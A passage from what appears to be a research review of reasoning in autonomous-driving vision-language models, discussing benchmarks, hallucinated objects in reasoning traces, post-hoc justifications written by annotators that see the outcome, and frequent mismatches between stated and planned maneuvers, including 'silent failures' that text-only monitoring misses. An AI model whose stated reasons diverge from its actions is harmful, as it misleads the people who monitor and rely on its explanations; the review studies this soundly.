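| InternVL | 62.9% | RecogDrive | 54.3% | −8.7 |
| Cosmos-Reason | 70.6% | Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | −33.7 |

They attribute the spread to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. In their view, Alpamayo's reward for agreement between the reasoning and the path keeps the reasoning close to typical driving and penalizes explanations that depart from it, even when they would correctly answer unusual causal questions. OpenREAD's developers had a language model grade its answers to driving questions separately from its path, which may have protected its ability to answer them. RecogDrive's developers applied reinforcement learning only to the path planner and left the language model unchanged.

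The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The comparison of rewards omits UniDrive-VLA, although the paper credits reward design with the whole gap between it and OpenREAD. RecogDrive's language model received no reward, so its loss must have come from earlier training or from a mismatch in the comparison, since RecogDrive was built on InternVL3 and the general model tested was InternVL-3.5. The other two models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, differ in much besides their rewards, including the general model they started from. The description of Alpamayo's reward also comes from the R1 paper rather than from documentation of version 1.5. Chembu and colleagues caution that they have three examples and did not retrain any model with a different reward.

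Another difficulty is that the scoring program counted answers it could not parse as wrong. ORION scored zero on the multiple-choice questions, which the researchers attributed to its output format. On yes-or-no questions alone, it scored 68.7% and would have ranked fourth.

Part of Alpamayo 1.5's loss must also come from something like unusable answers or a consistent preference for wrong ones. If training had erased everything Cosmos-Reason knew about causes but left it able to guess in the right format, its score would have fallen by 24.8 points, to about 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 8.9 points lower than that. It had not lost its general ability to answer questions, since it beat Qwen3.5 on nuScenes questions about objects in the tests by Mammen and colleagues.

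A look inside the networks does suggest that something unusual happened to Alpamayo 1.5. Chembu and colleagues recorded the internal state of each layer for many questions and measured its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The rank is 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and k when it is spread evenly over k directions. In the last ten layers, Cosmos-Reason-2 averaged between 43 and 58 on the first three levels of question, while Alpamayo 1.5 averaged between 1.4 and 3.7. On counterfactual questions, Alpamayo 1.5's rank recovered and its accuracy deficit shrank to 18.3 points. OpenREAD showed no such collapse in rank, so driving data alone does not necessarily cause it. However, the measurement cannot separate the effect of the reward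 from that of the rest of Alpamayo's training.

ImpromptuVLA's score of 69.3% also suggests that driving training does not generally reduce performance, although Chembu and colleagues did not test ImpromptuVLA's exact base model.

### From perception to decision

Inference errors also affect the final choice of action. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark called AutoDriDM in an earlier version, contains 6,650 questions about front-camera images at three levels. The object questions cover what matters most to the decision and what state an object is in. The scene questions cover weather, lighting and special circumstances such as roadworks. The decision questions cover the best action and whether a proposed action is safe.

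The strongest model tested, GPT-4.1, which is now old, scored 92.5% on weather and lighting, but 46.4% on special circumstances and 57.0% on choosing the best action. In two sizes of Qwen, better perception scores did not reliably go with better decisions. Most correlations between scores on different tasks lay between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no linear relationship. In high-risk scenes, one correlation between scene and decision scores for the 7-billion-parameter version was −0.23.

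The weak correlations could mean that models decide without making much use of what they have recognized. They could also arise if the object questions are about details irrelevant to the decision, or if the scores are noisy, since noise pushes correlations toward zero.

A test with 60 pairs of similar-looking scenes gives more direct evidence. A model that chooses the best action in half of the scenes should get both scenes of a pair right about 25% of the time if its errors are independent. Almost all models fell below the level expected from their own accuracy. This would happen if a model gave the same answer for both scenes because they looked alike, even though a small difference between them called for different actions. But with so few pairs, some of the larger shortfalls were statistically significant only at the loose threshold of p < 0.10.

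Tang and colleagues also sorted the flaws in the models' written reasoning into nine classes:

- logical reasoning error
- semantic feature omission
- model hallucination
- modality imbalance
- spatial relation misjudgment
- limited logical inference
- generalization deficit
- decision boundary instability
- target priority misjudgment

Logical errors were the most common for both sizes of Qwen, and omissions and hallucinations were also in the top three. The reasoning was sometimes wrong even when the answer was right. The error classes aren't clearly separated, though. "Omission" includes misreading a turn signal, which would be a scene hallucination if the model reported the wrong state, and logical errors are hard to distinguish from limited inference.

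The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL made a clear reasoning error when asked to pick all the special circumstances in a scene. It grouped the options into categories such as lighting and weather, then treated one choice from each as required, even when none applied. Its longer chain of steps did not prevent the error, and it scored well below what would be expected for its size.

To label reasoning flaws on a larger scale, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,500 examples. On 180 other examples, its labels exactly matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. Counts of reasoning errors based on such automatic labels can only be approximate.

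### Shuffled options and future events

If a model has a reason for its answer, the order of the options should not matter. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, tested this with FutureVQA, a set of about 2,700 human-written questions about driving videos, each with four options. They shuffled the options over several rounds and gave credit only if the model chose correctly every time.

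GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.2% in a single round to 66.1% over four rounds, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 79.1% to 69.1%. CogVLM, an older model, dropped from 53.1% to 29.3%. Guessing would produce much of this decline. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4 in one round and k + (1 − k)/256 over four. For GPT-4o, the first formula gives k ≈ 68%, so guessing alone would lower the score to about 68%, leaving only about two points for the order of the options to explain. For CogVLM, the same calculation predicts about 38%, well above the actual 29.3%, so the order probably mattered more. The paper's explanations are inconsistent, attributing the decline to shifts in the model's preferences in one place and to random guessing in another.

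In the main experiment, the models received five seconds of video, at one frame per second, and answered questions about the scene as it would be 1 to 12 seconds after the video ended. Again, they had to be right in every round. GPT-4o's score fell from 59.1% at one second to 31.6% at twelve. LLaVA-Video's fell less, from 53.7% to 43.4%, although it had been clearly worse than GPT-4o when both could see the image they were asked about.

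Some decline is unavoidable, because five seconds of video cannot show everything that will be on the road twelve seconds later. But this limit applied to both models, so GPT-4o's steeper decline suggests that being good at reading an image does not make a model good at predicting how the scene will develop.

Chang and colleagues describe two kinds of error behind such failures. In a contradiction, the model describes the current scene correctly but then describes a future that conflicts with it. In a timing error, it predicts plausible events at times that do not fit together. For example, a car and a pedestrian can cross the same intersection safely if the car leaves first. A model that predicts both events but gets their order wrong can still recommend the wrong maneuver.

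Training a model to predict, from past frames, how it would have described a later frame reduced the problem. Accuracy at twelve seconds rose from 38.1% to 43.6%.

### Reasons written after the fact

Training data is one source of bad reasoning. Developers often have a large VLM write the explanations a driving model learns from, and they commonly show the VLM the path that the human driver went on to take. The VLM therefore writes each explanation c from p(c | x, a), where x is the driving scene and a is the path, while the trained model has to write from p(c | x).

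If the driver turned right only because that was the way home, nothing in the images explains the turn. An annotator that knows about the turn and has to give a reason may invent one. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows an explanation of this kind that cites a mandatory-turn sign where there was none. A model trained on many such examples could learn to report signs wherever it is about to turn.

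The test of this effect used 100 scenes with hard braking, stops or sharp turns. Qwen3.5-397B explained each scene twice, from prompts that were identical except that one included the driver's path over the next five seconds as ten positions. Neither prompt asked the model to justify the path. Two people then rated all 200 explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| | Path hidden | Path shown |
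|---|---|---|
| Severe hallucinations | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Preferred in direct comparison | 60.5% | 24.0% |

The raters called the remaining 15.5% of comparisons a tie. A severe hallucination was an invented object, event, signal or interaction that mattered to the decision. Because only the path information differed between the prompts, the increase of 21 points is good evidence that revealing the outcome caused the annotator to hallucinate more. Revealing the outcome cannot be the only cause, since 29% of the explanations contained a severe hallucination even with the path hidden. The researchers picked scenes in which the driver departed sharply from a steady course, so the rates in routine driving may be much lower.

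For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA required that causes come from the video before the decision. This rule only partly prevents this problem, because labelers who knew the driver's maneuver could still have searched the earlier frames for anything that seemed to justify it.

The paired comparison examines only the annotations, so it does not show that a model trained on them inherits the flaw. A second experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They had Qwen3-VL-8B choose the driver's path from six candidates in 500 difficult scenes. It chose correctly 28.1% of the time when it saw the candidates from the start, and 56.6% when it had to commit to a maneuver before seeing them. They then trained copies of the model on answers from the large Qwen model. The copy trained on answers written with the candidates in view was correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the copy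 trained to decide on a maneuver first.

The second copy's reasoning also scored much higher for causal faithfulness (0.909 compared with 0.620). The judge was the same Qwen model that had written the training answers, so it may have favored reasoning that resembled its own. The accuracy figures, which do not depend on a judge, suggest that models learn to reason better from examples in which the decision comes before the answer is visible, although six unmarked candidates reveal less than the driver's actual path.

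## Audits of the reasoning models write while driving

Several research groups have collected the reasoning traces that driving models write as they plan and compared them with the scene. Their estimates of how often the traces are wrong range from almost never to more than half the time, even within the Alpamayo family of models.

### Scenes with one critical object

Nguyen and colleagues built the scenes for VLADriveBench in CARLA, so they knew what each one contained. Every scene had clear weather, no background traffic and one critical object: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Some pedestrians stood or walked in the test car's lane. Others crossed the road, and in half of the crossing scenes the pedestrians had enough time to get out of the way. The stopped car was in the test car's lane or the one beside it. ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 each drove every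 scene three times.

Three language models (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 2.5) then read each trace, along with the type and position of the real object. They labeled whether the trace mentioned the object, what color it gave for a traffic light, whether it contained anything invented and what maneuver it stated. The final label was the one most of the models chose. A person independently labeled 200 traces and agreed almost perfectly with the majority (kappa of at least 0.949 on all four labels). Such agreement is easier to reach in a simulator than with real footage, because the labelers know what is in the scene and only have to interpret the text.

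The table shows, in whole percentages, how often the traces mentioned the critical object when it was more than 20 meters, 10 to 20 meters and less than 10 meters away. A dash means there were too few observations.

| Critical object | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 39 / 25 / 100% | 71 / 75 / 83% | 76 / 76 / 86% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 26 / 98 / 61% | 89 / 100 / 50% | 92 / 100 / 62% |
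| Stopped car in the car's lane | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / – | 100 / 100 / – |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100 / 100 / 91% | 99 / 57 / 85% | 99 / 72 / 82% |
| Red light | 37 / 100 / 86% | 28 / 51 / 75% | 24 / 51 / 89% |
| Stop sign | 17 / 84 / 61% | 62 / 100 / 96% | 57 / 99 / 79% |

ORION's most worrying omission was the pedestrian in its own lane. At 10 to 20 meters, three quarters of its traces left the pedestrian out, compared with about a quarter of the Alpamayo models' traces. At the simulation's top speed of 8.5 meters per second, a car would reach a person standing 20 meters away in less than 2.4 seconds.

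Not every missing mention is an error. Some of the crossing pedestrians, for example, had already left the car's path when it came within 10 meters. The Alpamayo models also mentioned the car in the next lane much less often at 10 to 20 meters than from farther away, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models filter out objects that no longer matter. That does not explain why mentions rose within 10 meters.

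### Phantom cars and false movements

Each scene had only one critical object, so the labelers could easily recognize any other road user in a trace as a hallucination. The next table shows the share of traces that contained a hallucination at each of the same three distances, in whole percentages.

| Critical object | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 72 / 60 / 50% | 21 / 20 / 19% | 19 / 18 / 17% |
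| Pedestrian crossing | 36 / 55 / 32% | 3 / 2 / 2% | 4 / 2 / 4% |
| Stopped car in the car's lane | 31 / 0 / 8% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / – |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 31 / 39 / 2% | 0 / 40 / 35% | 1 / 12 / 22% |
| Red light | 9 / 2 / 14% | 14 / 18 / 6% | 11 / 11 / 4% |
| Stop sign | 27 / 0 / 3% | 1 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 1 / 1% |

Most of the objects ORION hallucinated were vehicles. One of them, a car 30 meters straight ahead, appeared so regularly that Nguyen and colleagues excluded it from the count, so the table understates ORION's hallucination rate. Including it would have raised the rate in scenes with crossing pedestrians to 84%. When a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 meters ahead, ORION's traces included a hallucinated object more than twice as often as they mentioned the pedestrian. ORION was trained to drive on CARLA data, so unfamiliar graphics cannot explain this.

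CARLA's simulated images may explain some of the Alpamayo models' errors. On an empty suburban route in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there. Nguyen and colleagues expect both models to write more accurate traces on images that resemble their training data.

The highest Alpamayo hallucination rate, 39.7%, was for R1 with a stopped car in the next lane. In most of these cases the car was real but the model wrongly described it as moving, as in "a white sedan is overtaking in the left lane." Such a hallucination could affect the plan, since an overtaking car is a good reason not to change lanes. When the stopped car was in the model's own lane, neither Alpamayo model hallucinated. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a single dominant obstacle makes the right decision obvious.

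### Light colors and contradictions

ORION's traces always mentioned the red light at 10 to 20 meters, but those that mentioned one less than 10 meters away gave the right color only 54.0% of the time, compared with 72.1% for R1 and 87.3% for Alpamayo 1.5. R1 did worse with green lights at 10 to 20 meters, giving the right color only 40.9% of the time. Reporting a red light as green could send the car into cross traffic, which is more dangerous than the needless stop that the opposite error may cause.

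Multiplying the mention rate by the color accuracy gives the approximate share of all traces that correctly report a red light. At 10 to 20 meters from the light, ORION has the highest share at 81%, followed by R1 at 50% and Alpamayo 1.5 at 43%. Within 10 meters, ORION has the lowest share at 46%, compared with 54% for R1 and 77% for Alpamayo 1.5.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked traces by hand for contradictions. In 14.3% of 126 ORION outputs (95% confidence interval 9.2% to 21.5%), the answers from its three rounds of questions contradicted one another. On an empty urban street, for example, ORION reported a stationary car 30 meters ahead in one answer and then cited the absence of other vehicles in the next. The rate for the Alpamayo models was below 0.2%, but their traces are only one sentence long, which leaves little room for contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues also saw Alpamayo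 switch between turning left and turning right in consecutive steps, but the rate does not include contradictions between plans.

### What 42.5% fidelity means

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) audited Alpamayo R1 on real footage from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They ran the model three times on each of 100 clips, changing only the random seed, and reported an overall fidelity of 42.5%. The scoring method does not support their simple summary that the reasoning matched the scene less than half the time.

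Software searched each trace for keywords in ten categories of objects and ten categories of actions. It compared the objects with automatic labels of the vehicles and people in the scene. If E is the set of objects in the trace, S the set of labeled objects and R the labeled objects that count as relevant because of their position, then

entity fidelity = |E ∩ S| / |E ∪ R|

This score averaged 35.3% over the 282 outputs with labeled obstacles. It penalizes omissions as well as inventions, and the definition of relevance is broad. A pedestrian counts if they are within 30 meters ahead of or behind the car and within 15 meters to either side, even if they are on the sidewalk behind it. If the scene contains a lead vehicle, a car in the next lane and that pedestrian, the trace "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" has an entity fidelity of only 1/3, even though it is true and gives a good reason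 for the maneuver. These traces, whose format NVIDIA calls Chain of Causation in *Alpamayo-R1*, are meant to explain a decision rather than list everything nearby.

The same definition of relevance affects the count of 94 missed pedestrians. Mayumu and colleagues describe these as 94 scenes in one place, but they tested only 100 scenes, and their stated share of 33.3% matches 94 of the 282 outputs. Each clip produced up to three outputs, so the omissions could come from as few as 32 clips. Some of the missed pedestrians may have been in danger, but the count does not separate them from people who had no bearing on the car's path.

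The other part of the fidelity score is action fidelity, which tests whether the trajectory carries out the stated action and averaged 49.6%. The overall score of 42.5% matches the plain average of the two parts, so a model could describe the road perfectly and still score low if its trajectory didn't follow the action it stated.

The audit's hallucination rate of 8.9% (25 cases) is closer to a measure of false statements about the scene. But it may be too low, because the audit counted any vehicle ahead and less than 4 meters to the side as a lead vehicle. Lanes are often about 3.5 meters wide, so a false claim that a vehicle was directly ahead could pass because of a car in the next lane. The audit confirmed 98.1% of claims about lead vehicles and 75.4% of those about crossing traffic.

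### Stops that were not completed

Mayumu and colleagues also found that the car continued in 37.9% of the cases where R1 wrote in its trace that it would stop. A trajectory passed their test only if its final speed was below 0.5 meters per second. Some of the failures may be reasoning-to-action errors, in which the car should have stopped but drove on, while others may be sensible plans in which the car was still braking when the trajectory ended. R1's trajectory covers only 6.4 seconds, and a car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 1.5 meters per second squared, needs more than nine seconds to stop.

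Paths matched the reasoning in 69.0% of cases where it called for deceleration, and in every case where it called for keeping the lane or moving slightly to one side. Of the 78 mismatches, 50 involved reasoning that called for slowing down or stopping. Mayumu and colleagues reported a mean consistency of 48.3% between reasoning and paths, and rated 53.3% of the outputs as low in consistency. These figures are hard to reconcile with only 78 mismatches in 300 outputs. The software may have given low scores to traces in which its keyword search found no action it could check.

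In 88 of the 100 clips, the three runs did not all produce the same explanation. Different wordings can express the same reason, so the model did not necessarily contradict itself in all 88. This variation still complicates another test, in which the researchers blurred the front camera's images and covered 10% of their area. Among 265 valid outputs, the path changed in 97.7% and the text in 85.3%. In 14.3%, the path changed but the text did not, which Mayumu and colleagues call a silent failure because somebody monitoring only the text would not notice the change. Both text and path can also change by chance, and the results include no matching comparison of repeated runs on undamaged images, so it is unclear how much of the change in paths came from the damage.

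Outputs with a fidelity of at least 50% had an average path error of 1.69 meters, compared with 2.28 meters for the rest. Better reasoning might produce better paths, but busy scenes could also explain the difference, because they contain more objects to leave out and are harder to drive through.

### Checking traces against the camera images

Judges who look at the images can notice errors that keyword matching would miss. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 reasoning traces from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove through AlpaSim's reconstructions of real streets. Human annotators watched the video up to the moment of planning but ignored the planned path. They accepted a trace as reliable only if the images supported its claims, the maneuver was safe and the stated reason justified the maneuver.

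They rejected 50 traces (33.3%). Of these, 43 contained claims that the images did not support, 7 proposed an unsafe maneuver and 6 were illogical. Some traces failed in two ways. In one example, the model wrote that it would keep its distance from a lead vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" when the vehicle was in the adjacent lane. The lenient check in the keyword audit could have passed this claim.

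The traces were most reliable for routine driving. The annotators accepted 61 of 75 traces about keeping the lane and 40 of 52 about following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes, 3 of 8 about yielding and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake. The last three maneuvers require the model to work out which lane leads where or whether a gap is large enough, and a single mistake about the lanes can make the whole explanation wrong. One annotator labeled most of the traces alone, and a second labeled ten of them and agreed on nine.

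Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, had Claude Opus 5 judge 730 traces from the same driving model against four camera frames taken at one instant. It marked 24.1% of the traces as wrong because they misdescribed the scene or proposed the wrong action. Mistakes about lanes were again prominent. In one scene, the driving model proposed moving left around a nonexistent stopped vehicle when there was a stop sign ahead. In another, it treated a van in the lane to its left as an obstacle in its own lane.

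Despite the model's errors, its text can still reflect what is in the images. Manalu and colleagues edited objects out of driving scenes and found that the new traces no longer mentioned those objects.

### Why the audits disagree

Familiar images alone do not guarantee a low error rate. Alpamayo 1.5 hallucinated in at most 21.7% of its traces in any CARLA scene, although it had no training on such images. On reconstructions of real streets, 43 of its 150 traces (28.7%) failed the human check for visual support. The CARLA rates were probably lower because those scenes were almost empty, so there were few cars in the next lane that the model could mistake for a lead vehicle.

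The selection of scenes also raised some of the rates. Yu, Feng and Elbaum picked examples to cover many kinds of scenes and maneuvers, so lane changes are much more common than on an ordinary drive. Karnik and colleagues generated six traces for each scene, with extra randomness, and built their dataset from scenes in which the traces contradicted one another. At least one trace in each of these scenes must therefore be false, which already gives an error rate of 16.7%, so the 24.1% they found is weak evidence about scenes in which all six traces agree.

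Longer traces are more likely to contain an error. If each statement has an independent 5% chance of being false, a trace with ten statements has a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). ORION's three answers contain many more statements than Alpamayo's single sentence, which may account for some of the gap between their hallucination rates. Length does not explain why ORION so often left out a pedestrian in its lane, because a longer text has more room to mention one.

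Judges also handle uncertainty differently. The human annotators in *Drive the Thoughts* rejected a claim that a lead vehicle was slower if its relative motion was unclear. Karnik and colleagues told their judge to mark such claims as unclear and left those traces out of the error rate. A second model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 67.8% of the traces correct on a random subset of 100 scenes, implying an error rate of 32.2%.

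Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) asked four annotators whether descriptions in driving traces matched the camera image, and the average kappa between pairs was only 0.475. In VLADriveBench, agreement between the person and the language models on hallucinations was 0.968, because the simulator data already specified what was in the scene. A difference of a few points between audits of real footage may therefore be due more to differences between the judges than between the driving models.

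### Better paths without better reasons

If a model plans from its reasoning, training that improves its paths might also improve its reasoning traces. Foutter and colleagues tested this by comparing an Alpamayo model trained only with supervised learning with one also trained with reinforcement learning. They gave both models the same 200 examples from a set of unusual driving scenes. An annotator used the image and both traces to judge whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each one fit the scene. The researchers separately measured which model's path was closer to the human driver's in steering and in forward progress.

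The reinforcement-learning model's steering improved most reliably when its reasoning was also better. But its steering also often improved when both models' explanations were equally poor, and even when the annotator preferred the supervised model's explanation. Gains in forward progress were similar whether or not the reasoning fit the scene, as long as the two explanations were alike. The supervised model did better only when the explanations differed and both were wrong.

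The result suggests that reinforcement learning can improve the path without correcting the reasoning trace. The action decoder also receives the images and ego history, so it can learn to use them better while the text stays the same. The result does not prove that the decoder does not use the text, since nobody changed the text while keeping the other inputs fixed.

The evidence is also limited because a single annotator made the judgments and some of the six categories contain few of the 200 examples. Foutter and colleagues do not say whether the two models were consecutive stages of one training run or separate releases. If they were R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, the newer language model and additional training data could explain some of the better paths. The researchers nevertheless took the mismatch seriously enough to train a critic that rewards sound reasoning separately from accurate paths.

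## Comparisons of the stated maneuver with the planned one

To find reasoning-to-action errors, researchers compare the text and the trajectory from the same output. They first have to express both in the same terms, and the measured rate of agreement depends heavily on how they do this. For Alpamayo 1.5, it ranges from 16% to 74%.

### From a sentence and a path to matching labels

Wagner and colleagues recorded KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes in southwestern Germany, partly to measure coherence. Most of the scenes are unusual, with road closures, accidents, construction zones, snow, darkness or overtaking at more than 100 km/h. In routine driving, almost any reasoning trace fits a car going straight at a steady speed, so agreement means little. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and the models plan the last five.

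The coherence score covers four actions: acceleration and steering in the first three seconds of the plan, and the same two in the last two seconds. Each action has five possible labels, such as "decelerate slightly" or "steer to the left". The software works in four steps:

1. A small language model turns the relevant part of the trace into a list of numbers, z. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
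2. The software compares z with a reference list μ_c for each label c and picks the closest one, ŷ = argmax cos(z, μ_c). The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge.
3. Fixed rules label the trajectory. The acceleration label depends on the change in speed divided by the time it takes. The steering label depends on how far the car ends up to one side of a straight line along its initial heading.
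4. The score is the share of the four actions for which the two labels match. An output is fully coherent only if all four match.

The rules for the trajectory use different thresholds at low and high speed.

| | Up to 60 km/h | Above 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Slight acceleration or braking | above 0.6 m/s² | above 1.2 m/s² |
| Strong acceleration or braking | from 2.5 m/s² | from 5.0 m/s² |
| Slight steering | from 0.5 m | from 0.2 m |
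| Full steering | from 1.5 m | from 0.6 m |

Suppose a model writes that it will slow down slightly and steer left around the cones, but its path continues straight at 50 km/h for the first three seconds. That part of the path gets the labels "maintain the current speed" and "steer straight", so neither action matches. If both actions match in the last two seconds, the score is 2/4.

Some mismatches are much smaller than this. A car that slows from 50 to 45 km/h in three seconds brakes at 0.46 m/s², which counts as maintaining speed. If the model's stated maneuver was to slow down slightly, the output is incoherent even though the car slows down.

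Bends in the road can also cause mismatches. At 50 km/h, a car covers 42 meters in three seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 meters, it moves about 0.87 meters sideways in that time (the distance squared, divided by twice the radius). The path then gets the label "steer slightly" even if the car stays in the middle of its lane, while a trace such as "keep lane" would probably get "steer straight". Wagner and colleagues do not report this problem, which is inferred from the scoring rules.

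### Coherence of ten models

Wagner and colleagues tested four driving models, three models built for robots, and three general-purpose models on 400 scenes. They also scored each path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with several reference paths. A path like the expert driver's gets up to 10 points, the right maneuver at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable maneuver that ignores the instruction up to 4. A path that leaves the road gets 1, and one that ends in a crash gets 0. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points, and a path that resembles none of the references starts from 3.5.

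| Model | Fully coherent outputs | Single actions that match | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 67% | 3.65 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 77% | 4.40 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 77% | 3.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 73% | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 71% | 4.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 61% | 3.57 |
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 59% | 3.13 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 61% | 4.69 |
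| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 56% | 5.06 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 50% | 2.15 |

Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths but was fully coherent in only 14% of the scenes. This is partly because full coherence requires all four actions to match. If each action had an independent 56% chance of matching, all four would match about 10% of the time (0.56⁴).

By the same calculation, Cosmos-Reason2 should have been fully coherent in about 20% of the scenes, but it was in 50%. Its actions therefore tended to match all together or not at all. Cosmos-Reason2 and Molmo2-ER often copied the car's past positions as their plan, and the scoring software replaced the copy with a straight path at constant speed. This could be one cause of the pattern, because if Cosmos-Reason2 had written "maintain the current speed" and "steer straight", the substitute path would match all four actions even though the model had not planned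 it.

The robot and general-purpose models also had to choose actions from a list of allowed phrases for each of the two periods, while the driving models wrote in their usual style. A typical Alpamayo trace, such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle," includes nothing about steering and does not distinguish the first three seconds from the last two, but the software has to derive four labels from it.

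To check whether borderline labels caused the disagreements, Wagner and colleagues also accepted the second-closest label. Matches rose by 11 points for both Alpamayo models, 10 for AutoVLA, and 1 to 5 for the six models that chose from the list. The researchers considered these increases small. Accepting a second label always helps a little, but the driving models' larger increases suggest that some of their mismatches arose when the software converted their text into labels. The software had scored 0.99 out of 1 on English paraphrases, but these were short commands such as "slow down slightly", which are easier to classify than a sentence about a lead vehicle.

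The mismatches also occur in languages other than English. When the three general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese, between 21% and 42% of their outputs were fully coherent.

### Which side was right

A mismatch is a reasoning-to-action error only if the stated maneuver is better than the planned one. To compare them, Wagner and colleagues turned the four stated actions into a path and gave it a planning score. They used a kinematic bicycle model, a simple motion model that treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. At each step, the heading θ changes with the speed v, the steering angle δ and the distance L between the wheels:

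θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + (vₖ · tan δₖ / L) · Δt

Each command has a fixed strength. Below 60 km/h, for example, "decelerate slightly" means braking at 1.29 m/s² and "steer to the left" means aiming for a point 3.29 meters to the left. Wagner and colleagues tuned these values on the dataset's training scenes so that the resulting paths would keep the right labels and stay close to expert drivers' paths.

The next table shows how often the stated actions scored higher than the original path when the two disagreed, excluding ties. The last column shows how the average planning score changed when the motion model carried out the stated actions.

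| Model | Disagreements won by the stated actions | Change in planning score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 86.0% | +0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.1% | +0.32 |
| OneVL | 80.0% | +0.51 |
| Molmo2-ER | 79.8% | +1.34 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 75.8% | +0.36 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 67.9% | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 67.6% | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.5% | +0.05 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 46.2% | −0.39 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 37.9% | −0.37 |

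In eight models, the stated maneuver was usually better than the planned one, a problem Wagner and colleagues describe as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder." But the gains for Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In the two Alpamayo models, the planned maneuver was usually better, so ignoring the text often improved the result.

By this measure, Alpamayo 2 made reasoning-to-action errors in at most about 33% of all scenes. It was not fully coherent in 86% of the scenes, and its stated actions scored higher than its planned path in at most 37.9% of those. The true share is lower if there were many ties, and ties are likely because so many paths start from the same 3.5 points. A higher score shows only that the stated maneuver was better than the path, not that it was right.

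### What the motion model adds by itself

A smooth motion model could improve a weak decoder's paths regardless of the text. It starts from the car's current motion and produces paths that a car can follow, using braking and steering strengths learned from experts. The scoring rules reward these qualities by giving 0 points to a plan whose initial velocity conflicts with the car's motion and by penalizing jerky paths.

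Let P be the score of the original path and M(text) the score of the stated actions after the motion model has carried them out. Let M(path) be the score the motion model would get from the original path's own four labels. Then

M(text) − P = [M(text) − M(path)] + [M(path) − P]

The first bracket measures whether the stated actions were better than the planned ones. The second measures what the motion model adds without the text. Wagner and colleagues report M(text) and P but not M(path), so their results cannot separate the two effects. They also did not run the motion model with the same fixed command in every scene or with commands taken from other scenes. Their only reference run used the expert driver's actions and scored 5.93.

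AutoVLA's paths were off by an average of 22.1 meters, but the median was only 7.9 meters, so a minority of extremely bad paths raised the average. Using the stated actions lowered the average to 9.0 meters. Some of that improvement could have come from replacing the worst paths with any reasonable ones. The two models with the weakest planning scores, Molmo2-ER and AutoVLA, also gained the most. That would happen if their text contained good plans, but also if the motion model repaired bad paths regardless of the text.

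OneVL provides better evidence that the stated actions were superior. Its original paths were off by only 3.7 meters on average, which left less room for improvement, yet its stated actions were better in 80% of the cases where the two disagreed.

For a strong planner, the motion model may have the opposite effect, because reducing a detailed path to four commands discards information. But four commands can still score higher than Alpamayo 2's 5.06, since the expert's scored 5.93. The commands that the software read from Alpamayo 2's traces were therefore worse than the expert's. The errors could come from the model's reasoning or from how its sentences were converted into commands.

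### Left and right

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST used a simpler comparison that ignores speed. They used a separate language model to identify outputs whose trace described a move to the left or right, then checked whether the path ended on that side of the car's initial heading.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between the median endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
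| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The last column shows the distance between the typical endpoint of the paths when the model had written "left" and the typical endpoint when it had written "right". For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the side on which the path ended no better than chance.

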